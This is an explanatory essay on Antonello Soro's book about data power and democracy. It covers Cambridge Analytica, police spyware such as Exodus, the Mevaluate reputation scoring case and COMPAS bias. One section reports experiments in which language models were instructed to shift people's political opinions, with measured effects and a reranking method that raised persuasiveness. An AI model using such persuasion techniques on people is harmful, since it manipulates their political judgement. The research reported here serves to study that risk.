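# Antonello Soro's "Democrazia e potere dei dati": algorithms, democracy and digital humanism

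## What is the book, and who wrote it?

*Democrazia e potere dei dati* ("Democracy and the power of data") is a 190-page essay by Antonello Soro on what digital technology does to democratic life. Baldini+Castoldi published it in October 2019 with the subtitle *Libertà, algoritmi, umanesimo digitale* ("Freedom, algorithms, digital humanism"). Soro was then president of Italy's independent data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (known as the Garante, or "guarantor"), so he was writing about companies and ministries that he also regulated.

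### Soro and the Garante

Soro, a Sardinian born in 1948, earned a medical degree at Cagliari and worked as a dermatologist. He entered politics through the youth movement of the Christian Democrats, the party that dominated post-war Italy, and was mayor of Nuoro from 1979 to 1980. He sat in the Chamber of Deputies from 1994 to 2012 and led the centre-left Democratic Party's group there from 2007 to 2009. In June 2012 Parliament elected him to the Garante's board, and he became its president.

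The choice drew complaints. IAPP's *Parliament appoints new Garante board* (2012), a notice from the international association of privacy professionals, reported criticism that Parliament had held no public discussion of the candidates and that those chosen were not specialists in data protection. The news site Blitz Quotidiano joked that a highly esteemed dermatologist would now look after its readers' privacy, and quoted the statute requiring members to be independent and recognised experts in law or computing. The complaint about competence was much weaker after Soro had spent seven years in the job, but it still helps in reading the book. He came to data from parliamentary politics, and his questions about technology are mostly a politician's questions about who holds power and who can contest it.

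The Garante has a four-member board and a staff office under it. Each chamber of Parliament elects two members, the four choose a president from among themselves, and members serve a single seven-year term, according to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica's *Conversione in legge del decreto-legge 7 agosto 2019, n. 75* (2019). The authority handles complaints from the public, carries out inspections, issues fines and gives opinions on draft laws. It can order a search engine to stop listing outdated news under a person's name, or a site to take down material that bullies a child. Presenting the report on 2019 in *Protezione dati, emergenza, democrazia*, Soro (2020) counted 8,092 replies to complaints and reports, and 1,443 data breach notifications.

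Some of this work was politically awkward. While the Five Star Movement was in government, the Garante fined Rousseau, the online platform on which the Movement's members voted. Blitz Quotidiano's *Antonello Soro, l'elogio del Garante nell'era della "algocrazia"*, a comment on Soro's annual speech of May 2019, mentions the hostile reaction of Luigi Di Maio, the Movement's leader and deputy prime minister.

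All these powers concern personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name or a tax number, but also a phone's location or a list of past purchases if someone could trace it back to an individual. Profiling is the automated use of such data to assess or predict a person's traits or behaviour. A shop might use it to guess what a customer will buy next. Italian law has provided since 2011 for profiling taxpayers by their risk of evasion. Soro's board pressed the revenue agency to use accurate data and remove irrelevant data, arguing that citizens have a right not to be wrongly marked as evaders.

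Since May 2018 the main source of the rules has been the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It replaced a 1995 directive, which each member state had turned into national law. A regulation applies directly, so it also limits what a national parliament may enact. Italy kept its existing privacy code and amended it to fit. Blitz Quotidiano singled out the principle of accountability as the real change of approach. Under this principle, an organisation must take responsibility for complying and be able to prove it. The GDPR also applies to companies outside Europe if they offer goods or services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour.

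The regulation also allowed the authorities to impose much heavier fines. In October 2019 the technology news site Key4biz reported that the Garante's fines for the first half of that year totalled €11 million. Soon afterwards, a single fine on the telecoms company TIM came to more than €27 million. Acting against the largest platforms is more complicated, because under the "one-stop-shop" rule the regulator in the country where a company is based leads investigations. Soro called the mechanism "highly controversial" in an interview for Politico with Manancourt (2020), in *Data Privacy*, though he defended its attempt to combine coordinated enforcement with an authority close to the citizen.

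Soro was originally due to leave office before the book appeared. The board had started work on 19 June 2012, so its term ended in June 2019, and Soro said farewell to Parliament in his annual speech of 7 May, *L'universo dei dati e la libertà della persona* (Soro, 2019). But Parliament had not elected a new board. The ordinary rules allowed the old one to continue for sixty days, until 17 August, and on 7 August the government issued a decree that added sixty more. *Legge 4 ottobre 2019, n. 107* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2019), which converted the decree into law, moved the limit to 31 December 2019, with the board limited to ordinary business and to acts that were urgent or could not be postponed.

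Soro attributed further postponements to a government crisis and then to the pandemic. In June 2020 he gave what amounted to a second farewell speech and asked Parliament to vote as soon as possible. The new board met on 29 July 2020 and elected the jurist Pasquale Stanzione as president, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Garante della privacy, Pasquale Stanzione eletto nuovo presidente* reported.

### The book and the speeches behind it

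*Democrazia e potere dei dati* was Soro's second book on the subject in two years. Fazi published the first, *Persone in rete. I dati tra poteri e diritti* ("People on the net. Data between powers and rights"), in 2018, and Tullini (2019) reviewed it in a labour law journal, in *Recensione a Antonello Soro, Persone in rete*. Soro wrote the new book with the collaboration of Federica Resta. A 2018 seminar programme in Blitz Quotidiano's *Ricominciamo dall'algoritmo* lists Resta under the Garante's name. Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister who was then a judge of the Constitutional Court, wrote the preface.

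Neither the full text nor a table of contents appears to be online. The evidence for the book's contents is therefore limited to the publisher's description and one review in the left-wing daily *il manifesto*, *La pigrizia dei sorvegliati* ("The laziness of the watched"; Fabozzi, 2019). The review quotes Soro's text and Amato's preface.

Soro's speeches as president fill some of the gap, because he plainly drew on them. Fabozzi quotes a passage from the book about people's habit of carelessly giving away their data, which it calls "fragments of freedom". The same Italian words, apart from a comma, appear in Soro (2019), *Giornata europea della protezione dei dati personali 2019*, a speech he gave that January. The publisher's description and his May 2019 speech both credit digital technology with the force "of epochal revolutions". The description also lists a "new geography of powers" among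 its subjects, a phrase Soro had used two years earlier as the subtitle of a talk, Soro (2017), *Big data e privacy*.

Shared phrases show that Soro reused sentences from his speeches in the book, but not that he reused every argument around them. The 2019 speeches are good evidence of what he thought in the months before publication, but a poor guide to which examples the book contains. The June 2020 speech is an even poorer guide, because the pandemic began between the book and the speech.

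### What the book covers

The publisher says the 190-page book covers predictive algorithms in the economy and finance, new forms of exploitation at work, artificial intelligence, the new geography of powers, the conflict between free expression and dignity on social networks, spyware, cybersecurity and digital currency. It says the discussion ranges from law to ethics and philosophy, and promises a rigorous book that is easy to read. At this length, several of the topics can hardly get more than a few pages each.

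A claim about power connects them. According to the publisher's summary, digital technology has changed the fabric of democracy and the structure of society, and has redrawn the reach of power and the limits of freedom. It has also taken the place of the "intermediate bodies" that disintermediation was meant to leave behind. These are organisations such as parties, unions and newspapers, which stand between the individual and the state. The wording is compressed, but it most likely means that the internet was supposed to let people do without such intermediaries and then became one itself.

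The review gives the most detail on spyware. Italian investigators can infect a suspect's phone with a trojan, a program that turns the phone into a live microphone and gives access to its contents. Fabozzi quotes Soro's objection that such a program can combine "in a single act" searches of the device, satellite tracking, interceptions of every kind and the collection of phone records. Amato adds in the preface that each of these should require its own authorisation from a judge. Safeguards that lawmakers attached to separate acts lose much of their effect when one program performs all those acts together.

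Fabozzi also describes the case of Exodus, spyware for police investigations that ended up as an app in Google's store, where about a thousand Android users with no connection to any inquiry downloaded it. In this reviewer's reading, though, the book is mainly about everyday habit and the data that people hand over without anyone forcing them, rather than investigators and spies.

### Two rejected extremes

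The publisher presents the book as a rejection of two "opposite extremisms" that too often trap people because change has come so fast. One is neo-Luddism, and the other is the temptation to delegate the management of private and public life to the neutrality of technology. An Italian reader of Soro's age would recognise the phrase *opposti estremismi*, which Christian Democrats used in the 1970s to place themselves between the violent left and the violent right. Soro began his career in the Christian Democratic party.

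The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. A neo-Luddite, in the loose modern sense, wants to halt or reverse digital technology. Soro thinks this is a mistake, and his speeches suggest that one reason is the benefits that would be lost. In May 2019 he said that the new technologies had brought gains humanity cannot give up, and that data contribute to the development of every science. He applied the point even to policing, where he did not want criminals to have an advantage over investigators merely because the law has trouble keeping up.

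Soro gave a less obvious reason in his January speech. He argued that the internet began as a means and has become the setting in which people exercise their rights or lose them. If he is right, staying offline offers little protection. A person who closes every account still has tax and medical records in a database, and still votes in elections that online campaigns have influenced. Soro also pointed to Estonia, which recognised internet access as a fundamental right and introduced electronic voting while placing significant limits on its citizens' privacy. Estonia's enthusiasm for technology had expanded freedom in some respects and reduced it in others, so the rules governing each use mattered more than any verdict on technology as a whole.

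The opposite error starts from the idea that a machine can safely decide because it has no interests. Soro was already attacking this idea by 2018, when Blitz Quotidiano's *Soro, Garante della Privacy*, on his annual report for 2017, ran under a headline that the algorithm is not neutral. Suppose, for example, that the police arrest someone, the newspapers report it, and a court later acquits them. If a search engine ranks pages by clicks, the old stories about the arrest may stay at the top while the acquittal becomes hard to find. The software works as its designers intended, but ranking by clicks was a choice, and it favours curious readers over the person acquitted. Soro argued in 2020 that search engines should instead rank such pages by how accurate and up to date they are, and should not leave decisions with such effects on fundamental rights to a computer procedure alone.

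Better design would answer only part of Soro's objection. He conceded in May 2019 that machines can reduce mistakes and the misuse of discretion, but in his view they cannot replace human evaluation and the guarantees of participation, transparency and access through which democracy works. Handing public decisions to even an accurate system would leave citizens with less opportunity to take part in them or challenge the result.

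Both refusals are perhaps too easy to agree with. The publisher's description names no neo-Luddite, and few governments would admit to handing public life over to a machine. Most real disputes fall between these extremes, and there Soro was willing to oppose particular technologies. He looked favourably on a European proposal for a moratorium on facial recognition, and criticised a plan for general biometric checks on public employees. In both cases he appealed to proportionality, the legal principle that a measure should not intrude on people more than its purpose requires. People who accept that principle can still disagree about almost any system, because they weigh the purpose and the intrusion differently.

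## How does Soro think concentrated data weakens democracy?

Soro argues that people give away data without much thought and that companies turn it into profiles. A few companies end up holding most of these profiles, and political campaigns adopt the companies' methods to influence voters. Fabozzi finds most of this argument in the book. The final step, the harm to elections, is clearest in Soro's farewell speech of May 2019, whose text also circulates as Soro (2019), *Relazione annuale 2018 del Presidente dell'Autorità Garante*.

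### From habit to politics

Soro's argument starts with the "fragments of freedom" that people give away out of habit. One purchase or location reveals little about a person, but many combined reveal much more. In January 2019 Soro said that data increasingly embody relations of power between people. A company that knows someone's debts and daily route has an advantage over that person, even if it never publishes the information.

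Fabozzi illustrates the habit with voice assistants, which he compares to a trojan that people buy for themselves and put in the place of honour at home. The device should respond only to a command such as "Alexa". Fabozzi thinks it evidently does more, because American judges, after a first case in Arkansas in 2015, have increasingly ordered Amazon to hand over household recordings in murder inquiries. That inference is weak, since judges could also request recordings that followed a genuine command. Vizzoni (2020), in a media law journal, supports the worry better, finding that assistants can capture almost any information released around them. Soro himself complained more modestly in May 2019 that people often do not know the risks of the smart speakers and appliances they bring home.

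Companies then assemble the data into profiles. Soro distinguished "transactive" identities, which reconstruct a person as a consumer, from "predictive" ones, which anticipate what the person will do. Advertisers use the predictions to decide whom to approach and with what offer, and political campaigns face much the same decision. If a profile can identify customers who might change phone company, a similar one might identify voters who could change party. Stegher (2023) describes this move from commerce into election campaigns and finds that neither Italian nor European rules address it adequately.

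Soro says nudging has made this move along with profiling. Nudging means steering people's choices by how options are presented, without forbidding any. A platform that reminded only some of its users to vote would be nudging them. Soro tends to treat nudging and targeted advertising together, but advertising is closer to ordinary persuasion. The difference matters because people can recognise an advertisement and argue with it, whereas they may never learn that other users saw a different screen.

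Soro argues that the concentration of profiles in a few companies makes all this worse, because it gives those companies the power to influence matters of public importance. He says this harms two democratic safeguards, the free formation of voters' choices and normal competition between parties. He does not explain how, but opponents cannot answer a message they never see, and a party that reaches voters through a private platform depends on the platform owner's rules. Soro also borrows from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who argued that a ruling class holds power partly through culture and consent. Soro says this kind of hegemony now rests on the ability to steer behaviour through "permanent persuasion".

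### Does targeting change votes?

Soro's main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy in the SCL group. It obtained Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic who had built an app to collect it. The Garante issued a prohibition order in the case, and Soro linked the case to a new EU rule penalising the unlawful use of personal data to influence elections.

In May 2019 Soro said that a few companies are "capable" of decisive effects, but neither that speech nor the January one names an election that targeted messages decided. One can accept that companies hold a worrying power and still doubt that anyone has yet won an election with it, and the evidence on Cambridge Analytica roughly supports that position.

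The most detailed account is the final letter to Parliament from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British counterpart of the Garante (ICO, 2020). Its investigators went through 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. They found that the company had bought commercial data, by one estimate over 130 billion data points, mainly about American voters, and combined it with the Facebook material. But it had built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools, and its staff were concerned about their leaders' public statements on the company's influence. The investigators found no involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party.

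In January 2019 Soro had also said that foreign powers were behind many of the hidden, personalised advertisements revealed in the affair. The ICO found no additional evidence of Russian involvement on the company's servers, though it had referred reports of possible Russian activity to the National Crime Agency because they were outside its own remit.

Some coverage treated the regulator's letter as an acquittal. The headline of the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) is wrong even by the letter's own account, since the regulator described poor data practices that would probably have led to further action had the company kept trading. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the letter was a limited reply to a parliamentary committee, which pro-Brexit figures had spun as a finding of no wrongdoing. That objection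 is fair, but the regulator examined how the company handled data and did not measure whether the messages changed anyone's vote.

Experiments can measure persuasion directly, and the largest ones use AI systems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In the treatment groups, the model argued for a set position. The researchers then compared these participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

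The conversations moved opinion by 8.34 points when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points when they were told to supply facts and evidence. In a follow-up on one model a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Personal data added very little. The researchers tried three methods of personalisation. All three gave the models people's starting attitudes and their reasons for them, and two also gave details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the effect of the plain instruction, and no method added more than one point in any study.

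This result is a problem for Soro's argument, which depends on the profile being what makes persuasion dangerous, but the experiment has two limitations. The models received only the answers to a short questionnaire, far less information than a platform gathers over years. The experiment also personalised the argument, whereas campaigns use data to choose the audience as well. The ICO found that AggregateIQ, a firm linked to Cambridge Analytica that placed advertisements for Vote Leave, worked with voters sorted by how persuadable they seemed. A generic message may achieve more if it reaches only undecided people, and an experiment that assigns participants at random cannot measure that advantage.

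Researchers still disagree about the value of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that it is decisive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) is more cautious. It summarises evidence that GPT-4 has beaten human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but also notes that in other large studies targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. A win over human debaters could also be due as much to the model's skill as to the information.

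Newer models have strengthened the general worry about persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven of them in two survey experiments and found that they shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements. However, the experiments measured attitudes in a survey, and voters in a real campaign hear from both sides and can stop listening.

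The findings also complicate the link between concentrated data and persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, which raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial one. Anyone with modest resources could do something similar without a store of personal profiles. The big developers' advantage lies in how they train their models. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in size but trained differently, differed by 3.5 points, so the developer's training choices affected persuasion far more than personal data did.

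### Hostile feeds and computing power

In May 2019 Soro said that even when nobody is targeting people, ranking algorithms favour content that unites them in hostility to a "convenient enemy", and that this pushes society towards extremes. Slow, reasoned thought attracts less attention. Filters and their own biases then enclose people in bubbles, so a global network produces closed groups.

The 2020 US election provided a good test, because Meta let outside academics change what consenting users saw. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The Facebook users saw less uncivil content, as Soro would predict. But users on both platforms saw more political and more untrustworthy content, and their polarisation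 did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the bubble more directly by cutting users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on attitudes either.

Soro seems to be right that ranking can favour hostile material, but his claims about its effects seem much less well supported. However, three months with a changed feed is a short time to undo years of use, and the participants still lived among people whose feeds had not changed. Changing one reader's feed also would not show whether ranking has altered how politicians and newspapers behave.

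Soro said in his speech that sovereignty, which classically rested on the exclusive right to use legitimate force, now rests on the control of computing power. He was referring partly to the rivalry between the United States and China, which both gained their lead by collecting data on a massive scale under weak privacy rules. He also said that companies and the government in China shared information so freely that the state could score its citizens' conduct. He applied his claim about sovereignty to private companies too, arguing that a democracy could not accept a system in which platforms set people's rights and duties through software and standard contracts.

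This exaggerates the platforms' sovereignty. Facebook cannot send anyone to prison, and it paid the £500,000 fine that the British regulator imposed. The narrower complaint about private rule-making is harder to dismiss, because a platform's owner can change the terms for millions of users overnight without giving them a vote. Soro's answer is to bring computing power within democratic politics and law. In June 2020 he asked Parliament and the government whether Italy should invest in a public cloud for its most important data.

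### Paying with freedom

Soro thinks people keep using the services despite the danger because it is hard to see what they give up. In May 2019 he spoke of "voluntary servitudes", in which people give up larger or smaller portions of their freedom in exchange for useful services. He describes those willing to make this exchange as a new digital underclass, a "Fifth Estate". In Italian the "Fourth Estate" can mean the working class, as in Giuseppe Pellizza da Volpedo's painting of marching labourers, so the phrase places the users of free services a step below the industrial worker. Soro adds that data now play the role that capital and labour used to play.

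One response would be a "data dividend", under which technology companies would share with users some of the wealth they make from users' data. Soro grants that the proposal aims to correct a very unequal relationship, but he objects that it still treats personal data as something to sell. Data are both an economic resource and the object of a fundamental right, and a payment addresses only the resource. Users would be better off with some money than if they gave their data away for nothing, but the company would know just as much about them, and the offer would tempt poor people most. If the harm is to elections, paying users also does nothing for everyone else who has to live with the result.

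Soro is more hopeful about data portability, the GDPR right to move one's data from one service to another. It should weaken lock-in, where people stay with a company because they would lose too much by leaving. He thinks it would work best combined with interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together. People can take their photographs and contacts to a rival social network, but there is little point in moving if their friends stay behind. Interoperable networks would let them write to each other anyway, as people with different email providers do. Soro even calls data protection "antitrust by design", and suggests that authorities might treat evasive privacy notices as unfair commercial practices and the unlawful pooling of datasets as an abuse of dominance.

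This remedy partly conflicts with the rest of his case. Portability works when users make deliberate choices about their data, but Soro's argument begins with people who do not. It also makes data easier to move between companies, and the Cambridge Analytica affair began when data left Facebook through an outside developer's app. Interoperability might reduce the power of the largest platforms but give careless or dishonest firms more chances to obtain the same information.

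### Police trojans and Exodus

The state can also gather intimate data in one place, and Italian prosecutors were already doing so with police trojans. In a formal report to Parliament and the government, *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sulla disciplina delle intercettazioni*, Soro (2019) called trojans undoubtedly useful, since investigators no longer have to enter a building to plant a microphone. He did not want to abolish them, but he objected that the law on interception had developed around much simpler equipment.

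A judge who authorises a trojan on a phone cannot know which homes it will enter, because the phone goes everywhere with its owner. Italian law gives private homes special protection. As Fabozzi explains, a 2017 reform required the judge to specify when and where the microphone could be on, except in mafia and terrorism cases. The next government suspended the reform, and a later anti-corruption law extended the exception to crimes by public officials. Fabozzi notes that the first person caught under the looser rules was Luca Palamara, a prosecutor and former president of the magistrates' association, which had criticised the stricter rules.

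The 2017 reform allowed trojans only for listening to in-person conversations. The software can also search the device, track its owner and collect phone records, which is why Soro and Amato think a single authorisation covers too much. Soro adds that some programs can erase their traces or even alter the data they collect. Amato's separate authorisations would be of limited use with such a program, because nobody could check afterwards whether the police had kept to them. Soro's request for a ban on trace-erasing software is therefore probably more important in practice than Amato's point.

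The Exodus case showed how badly things could go. Gallagher (2020) reconstructed it in *Exodus* from interviews and 170 pages of legal documents. eSurv, a small company in Catanzaro, made the spyware. With the help of phone networks, police would cut off a suspect's data connection, then send instructions to download an app that would supposedly restore it. The app contained no spyware, so it passed Google's automatic checks, but it let eSurv install the spyware afterwards.

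In October 2018 a technician working for prosecutors in Benevento noticed that the connection to Exodus kept dropping. The system ran on a server that anyone on the internet could reach with a username and password. Investigators later found about 80 terabytes of unencrypted material on an Amazon server in Oregon, much of it from secret inquiries into the mafia, terrorism and corruption. According to police documents, eSurv employees had also spied on more than 230 people who were not authorised targets. They had made over 3,800 audio recordings from the phone of one woman in Crotone. Two executives faced criminal charges. One denied carrying out unlawful surveillance and the other said he had known nothing about it.

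Security Without Borders' *Exodus* (2019), the technical report that made the spyware public, found that most of the apps had a few dozen installations each and one had more than 350.

Soro first reacted publicly in ANSA's *The "Exodus" Trojan Case* (2019), where he called the affair "appalling" and attributed it to a flaw in the software. In his report to Parliament, he therefore asked for a ban on trojans that spread through platforms open to everyone, and on storing intercepted data in foreign clouds. If such trojans were not banned, he wanted the program to start collecting data only after a check that it was on the device named in the judge's order. This check would have protected people who downloaded the app by accident, but it would have done little against employees who chose their own victims.

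Soro came closer to that problem in a newspaper article, *Intercettazioni e tecnologia, i pericoli da evitare* (Soro, 2019), in which he blamed the delegation of investigative work to private firms that often lacked the necessary skills or reliability. Each prosecutor's office could hire its own suppliers, so checking them all was difficult. The Naples office reached a similar conclusion and, as Gallagher reported, stopped working with surveillance companies that had not passed security tests.

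Spyrtacus, another Italian spyware program, spread in the same way as Exodus. TechCrunch identified the Italian company SIO as the maker of the malicious Android apps that carried it. Its distributors began on Google Play in 2018, but by 2019 they had moved to web pages imitating well-known Italian internet companies. A ban limited to app stores would not have covered those pages, but Soro's wording might have, because it applied to any freely accessible platform.

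## What does Soro fear when algorithms judge people?

Algocracy (in Italian *algocrazia*) is rule by algorithm, in which automated systems make or shape decisions about people. Soro used the word in a section heading of his May 2019 speech. He said some countries were moving towards "predictive" justice and letting algorithms make even decisions about guilt, liberty and punishment. Developers were designing algorithms to assess which embryos were fit to implant and which hospital patients would survive. He also mentioned predictive policing, the algorithmic management of delivery riders, and services that score people's reputations.

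Soro objected that algorithms make mistakes and, if they contain prejudices about gender, ethnicity or class, can repeat those prejudices on a huge scale. He thought some assessments, such as whether a person is professionally reliable, need human discretion. He also argued that people judged by tendencies inferred from their past behaviour lose the "right to the present", because only their past counts in predicting their future. He borrowed a phrase from the economist Federico Caffè to warn against replacing people with numbers.

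His examples do not all raise the same problems. An embryo has no past behaviour, so it cannot lose a right to the present. A patient's chance of survival is mostly a question of fact, and a more accurate estimate is better, although doctors still need discretion in acting on it. A rider who gets fewer shifts because of last month's late deliveries might reasonably make all three complaints.

Soro also described a case that did not depend on a computer, in which a cooperative pinned each employee's professional assessment on the company noticeboard as emoticons. The Garante declared the practice unlawful, and Soro called it a pillory incompatible with the workers' dignity.

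### What perfect accuracy would fix

A system that never made a wrong prediction would remove the complaint about mistakes and much of the complaint about prejudice, but it would be accurate only about the thing it predicts. If the police search people in one district more often than in others, a perfect forecast of arrests would reproduce that imbalance, even if people in every district broke the law equally often.

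People would still need to use discretion wherever there is no correct answer for the system to match. Later events can show whether a defendant reoffends, but data can't settle how much that risk should count against his children's need for him at home, because that is a question of values. Professional reliability is somewhere in between, since missed deadlines are facts but people can disagree about how many make someone unreliable.

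More accurate forecasts would make the loss of the right to the present worse, since institutions would have more reason to rely on them. Simoncini (2019), in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale*, compares predictive algorithms to the oracle at Delphi, which in Sophocles is always right but never gives reasons. Laius learns that his son will kill him, and what he does to prevent it brings about his death. Similarly, if a bank charges a borrower more because of a poor credit score, the borrower becomes more likely to default, which makes the score look accurate.

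Still, lenders and parole boards have to use the past, and a perfect forecaster would also foresee which people were going to change, so Soro's phrase cannot rule out all use of the past. A more defensible version is that people should be able to improve the judgement by what they do now, and that old facts should eventually stop counting. Soro's own practice fits this version, since his authority had search engines delist some old convictions, for example where a court had agreed to leave the conviction off the person's record certificate, so that the person could return to ordinary life.

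### The Mevaluate rating

Mevaluate was a planned online platform for scoring the reputations of people and companies. Its promoters, an Irish holding company with an Italian subsidiary and a non-profit association, first wrote to the Garante about it in June 2015. They said it would expose fake reputations and help members check suppliers, customers and job applicants.

Users would upload documents such as criminal record certificates, tax certificates, court rulings, diplomas and awards for civil valour. "Reputational consultants" would check that these were genuine, and an algorithm would turn them into a five-part rating. According to Galli's *Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione* (2023), criminal, tax and civil records would each receive a letter from A to Z. Education would receive a number from 0 to 100, as would work and civic engagement combined. The best possible rating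 would be A-A-A-100-100 and the worst Z-Z-Z-0-0.

Users could also create a profile "against" somebody else, and earn royalties based on how often others viewed the profiles they had created. Members were to put a clause in their contracts requiring workers, contractors and customers to agree to the publication of documents about them, and anyone who refused would not get the contract.

The Garante banned the whole scheme in November 2016 (Garante Privacy, *Piattaforma web per l'elaborazione di profili reputazionali*, 2016). Soro signed the decision as president and rapporteur, the board member responsible for presenting the case. The board said that reputation was closely tied to dignity, and that this scheme had no basis in law, unlike the official ratings already in use for companies. It did not consider consent free when people could lose a job by refusing, or had to join in order to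 answer a hostile profile.

The board also found no proof that Mevaluate's rating algorithm worked. It pointed out that an award for civil valour does not in itself make someone more credible. People could not contest their ratings. Security relied mainly on passwords, with encryption only for judicial data. The royalties might also encourage people to inform on each other.

Mevaluate could have fixed several of these faults with better evidence and encryption. But the board also doubted whether any automated system should decide something as delicate as a reputation. This is Soro's argument about discretion, and it would apply even to a version without these faults. The argument had little influence on the later court rulings because they were mainly about consent.

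The first ruling, Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza n. 5715/2018* (2018), lifted most of the ban. The judge held that private parties could set up rating systems without a special law, and that Mevaluate's members had agreed to take part. The ban remained for data about people outside the association, who had not agreed. The Garante appealed, and the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court for civil cases, overturned the ruling in May 2021. It held that consent is valid only if people can know the algorithm's "executive scheme" and the elements that go into it. The Rome court then ruled against Mevaluate in June 2022, because Mevaluate's rules showed which factors counted more than others but not how those factors produced a result.

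In October 2023 the Court of Cassation changed its position. According to QuotidianoPiù (2023), it required a detailed and unambiguous description of the procedure, but said that users did not need to see or understand the mathematics. It also rejected the demand for the "specific weight" of each factor. QuotidianoPiù says the case went back to a lower court, but Rapisarda (2023), in *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico dei dati personali*, writes that the order decided the merits and annulled the Garante's ban. Rapisarda's account is probably correct, since Galli also calls the order definitive.

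Galli thinks the Cassation should have ruled against Mevaluate under its own test, and uses invented numbers to show why the weights matter. If crimes against the person had a starting value of 10 and a weight of 5, and offences against public morals had a value of 5 and a weight of 10, both would come to 50, and an aggravated assault would count the same as public indecency. Members could not tell from the published rules whether the real system did anything like this.

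The rules also did not specify the relevant time periods. Older facts counted for less, unless a second fact of the same kind cancelled the reduction, but members could not know when their past would stop counting against them. This is perhaps the clearest practical example of what Soro meant by losing the right to the present, and Galli considers the system behind it a simple calculation rather than artificial intelligence.

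Clearer rules would have solved only part of the problem. Brutti (2024) argues in *Mito del consenso e rating reputazionale* that a right to explanation is not always an effective remedy. Employers would still see a woman's Q even if she understood exactly why her civil record earned it.

Complaints about scoring have continued. Garante Privacy (2026) describes an inquiry, opened after numerous complaints, into how Cerved Group handled personal data for a scoring service offered by another company, Major 1. Some of the people concerned had asked other data companies, including Experian, what information they held about them. The companies replied that they had nothing negative that would justify a poor assessment.

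### COMPAS and the case of Eric Loomis

The best-known test case for the claim about bias is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on their criminal history and a questionnaire. Soro did not name it in May 2019, but Italian lawyers often cite it when they discuss predictive justice.

Celotto, in *Algoritmi e algoretica*, recounts how a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years after the COMPAS algorithm had classed him as high risk. Its maker treated it as a trade secret, so Loomis could not examine it. He argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process and that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The second argument is close to Soro's complaint about numbers taking the place of people.

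The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in 2016. Celotto writes that the sentence was based on the algorithm, but the court said that a score could not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. The warnings probably helped judges only a little, because a judge who knows that a tool may be biased still cannot tell whether it is wrong about a particular defendant.

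Also in 2016, Angwin, Larson, Mattu and colleagues published *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. They obtained risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| ProPublica's figures for Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
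|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the third row was the proper test of fairness, and that the tool passed it because a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

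Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both sides if the groups reoffend at different rates. In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 30 people and wrongly flags 20, which is 40% of those who would not reoffend. In the second, it correctly flags 12 and wrongly flags 8, which is 10% of those who would not reoffend.

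Perfect prediction would remove this conflict, since nobody would be wrongly flagged. The data about who reoffends would still be biased, because COMPAS researchers could observe only new charges and arrests, and some offenders are more likely than others to get caught.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data. This inflated the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45% but barely affected the error rates in the first two rows. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, asked people recruited online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants. Their pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

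Lin, Jung, Goel and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They found that people did worse than algorithms when they did not learn right away whether each guess was correct, as in real courts. The evidence on COMPAS therefore gives good support to Soro's warning about unequal errors, but much weaker support to the idea that people would predict better.

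### China's "life on points"

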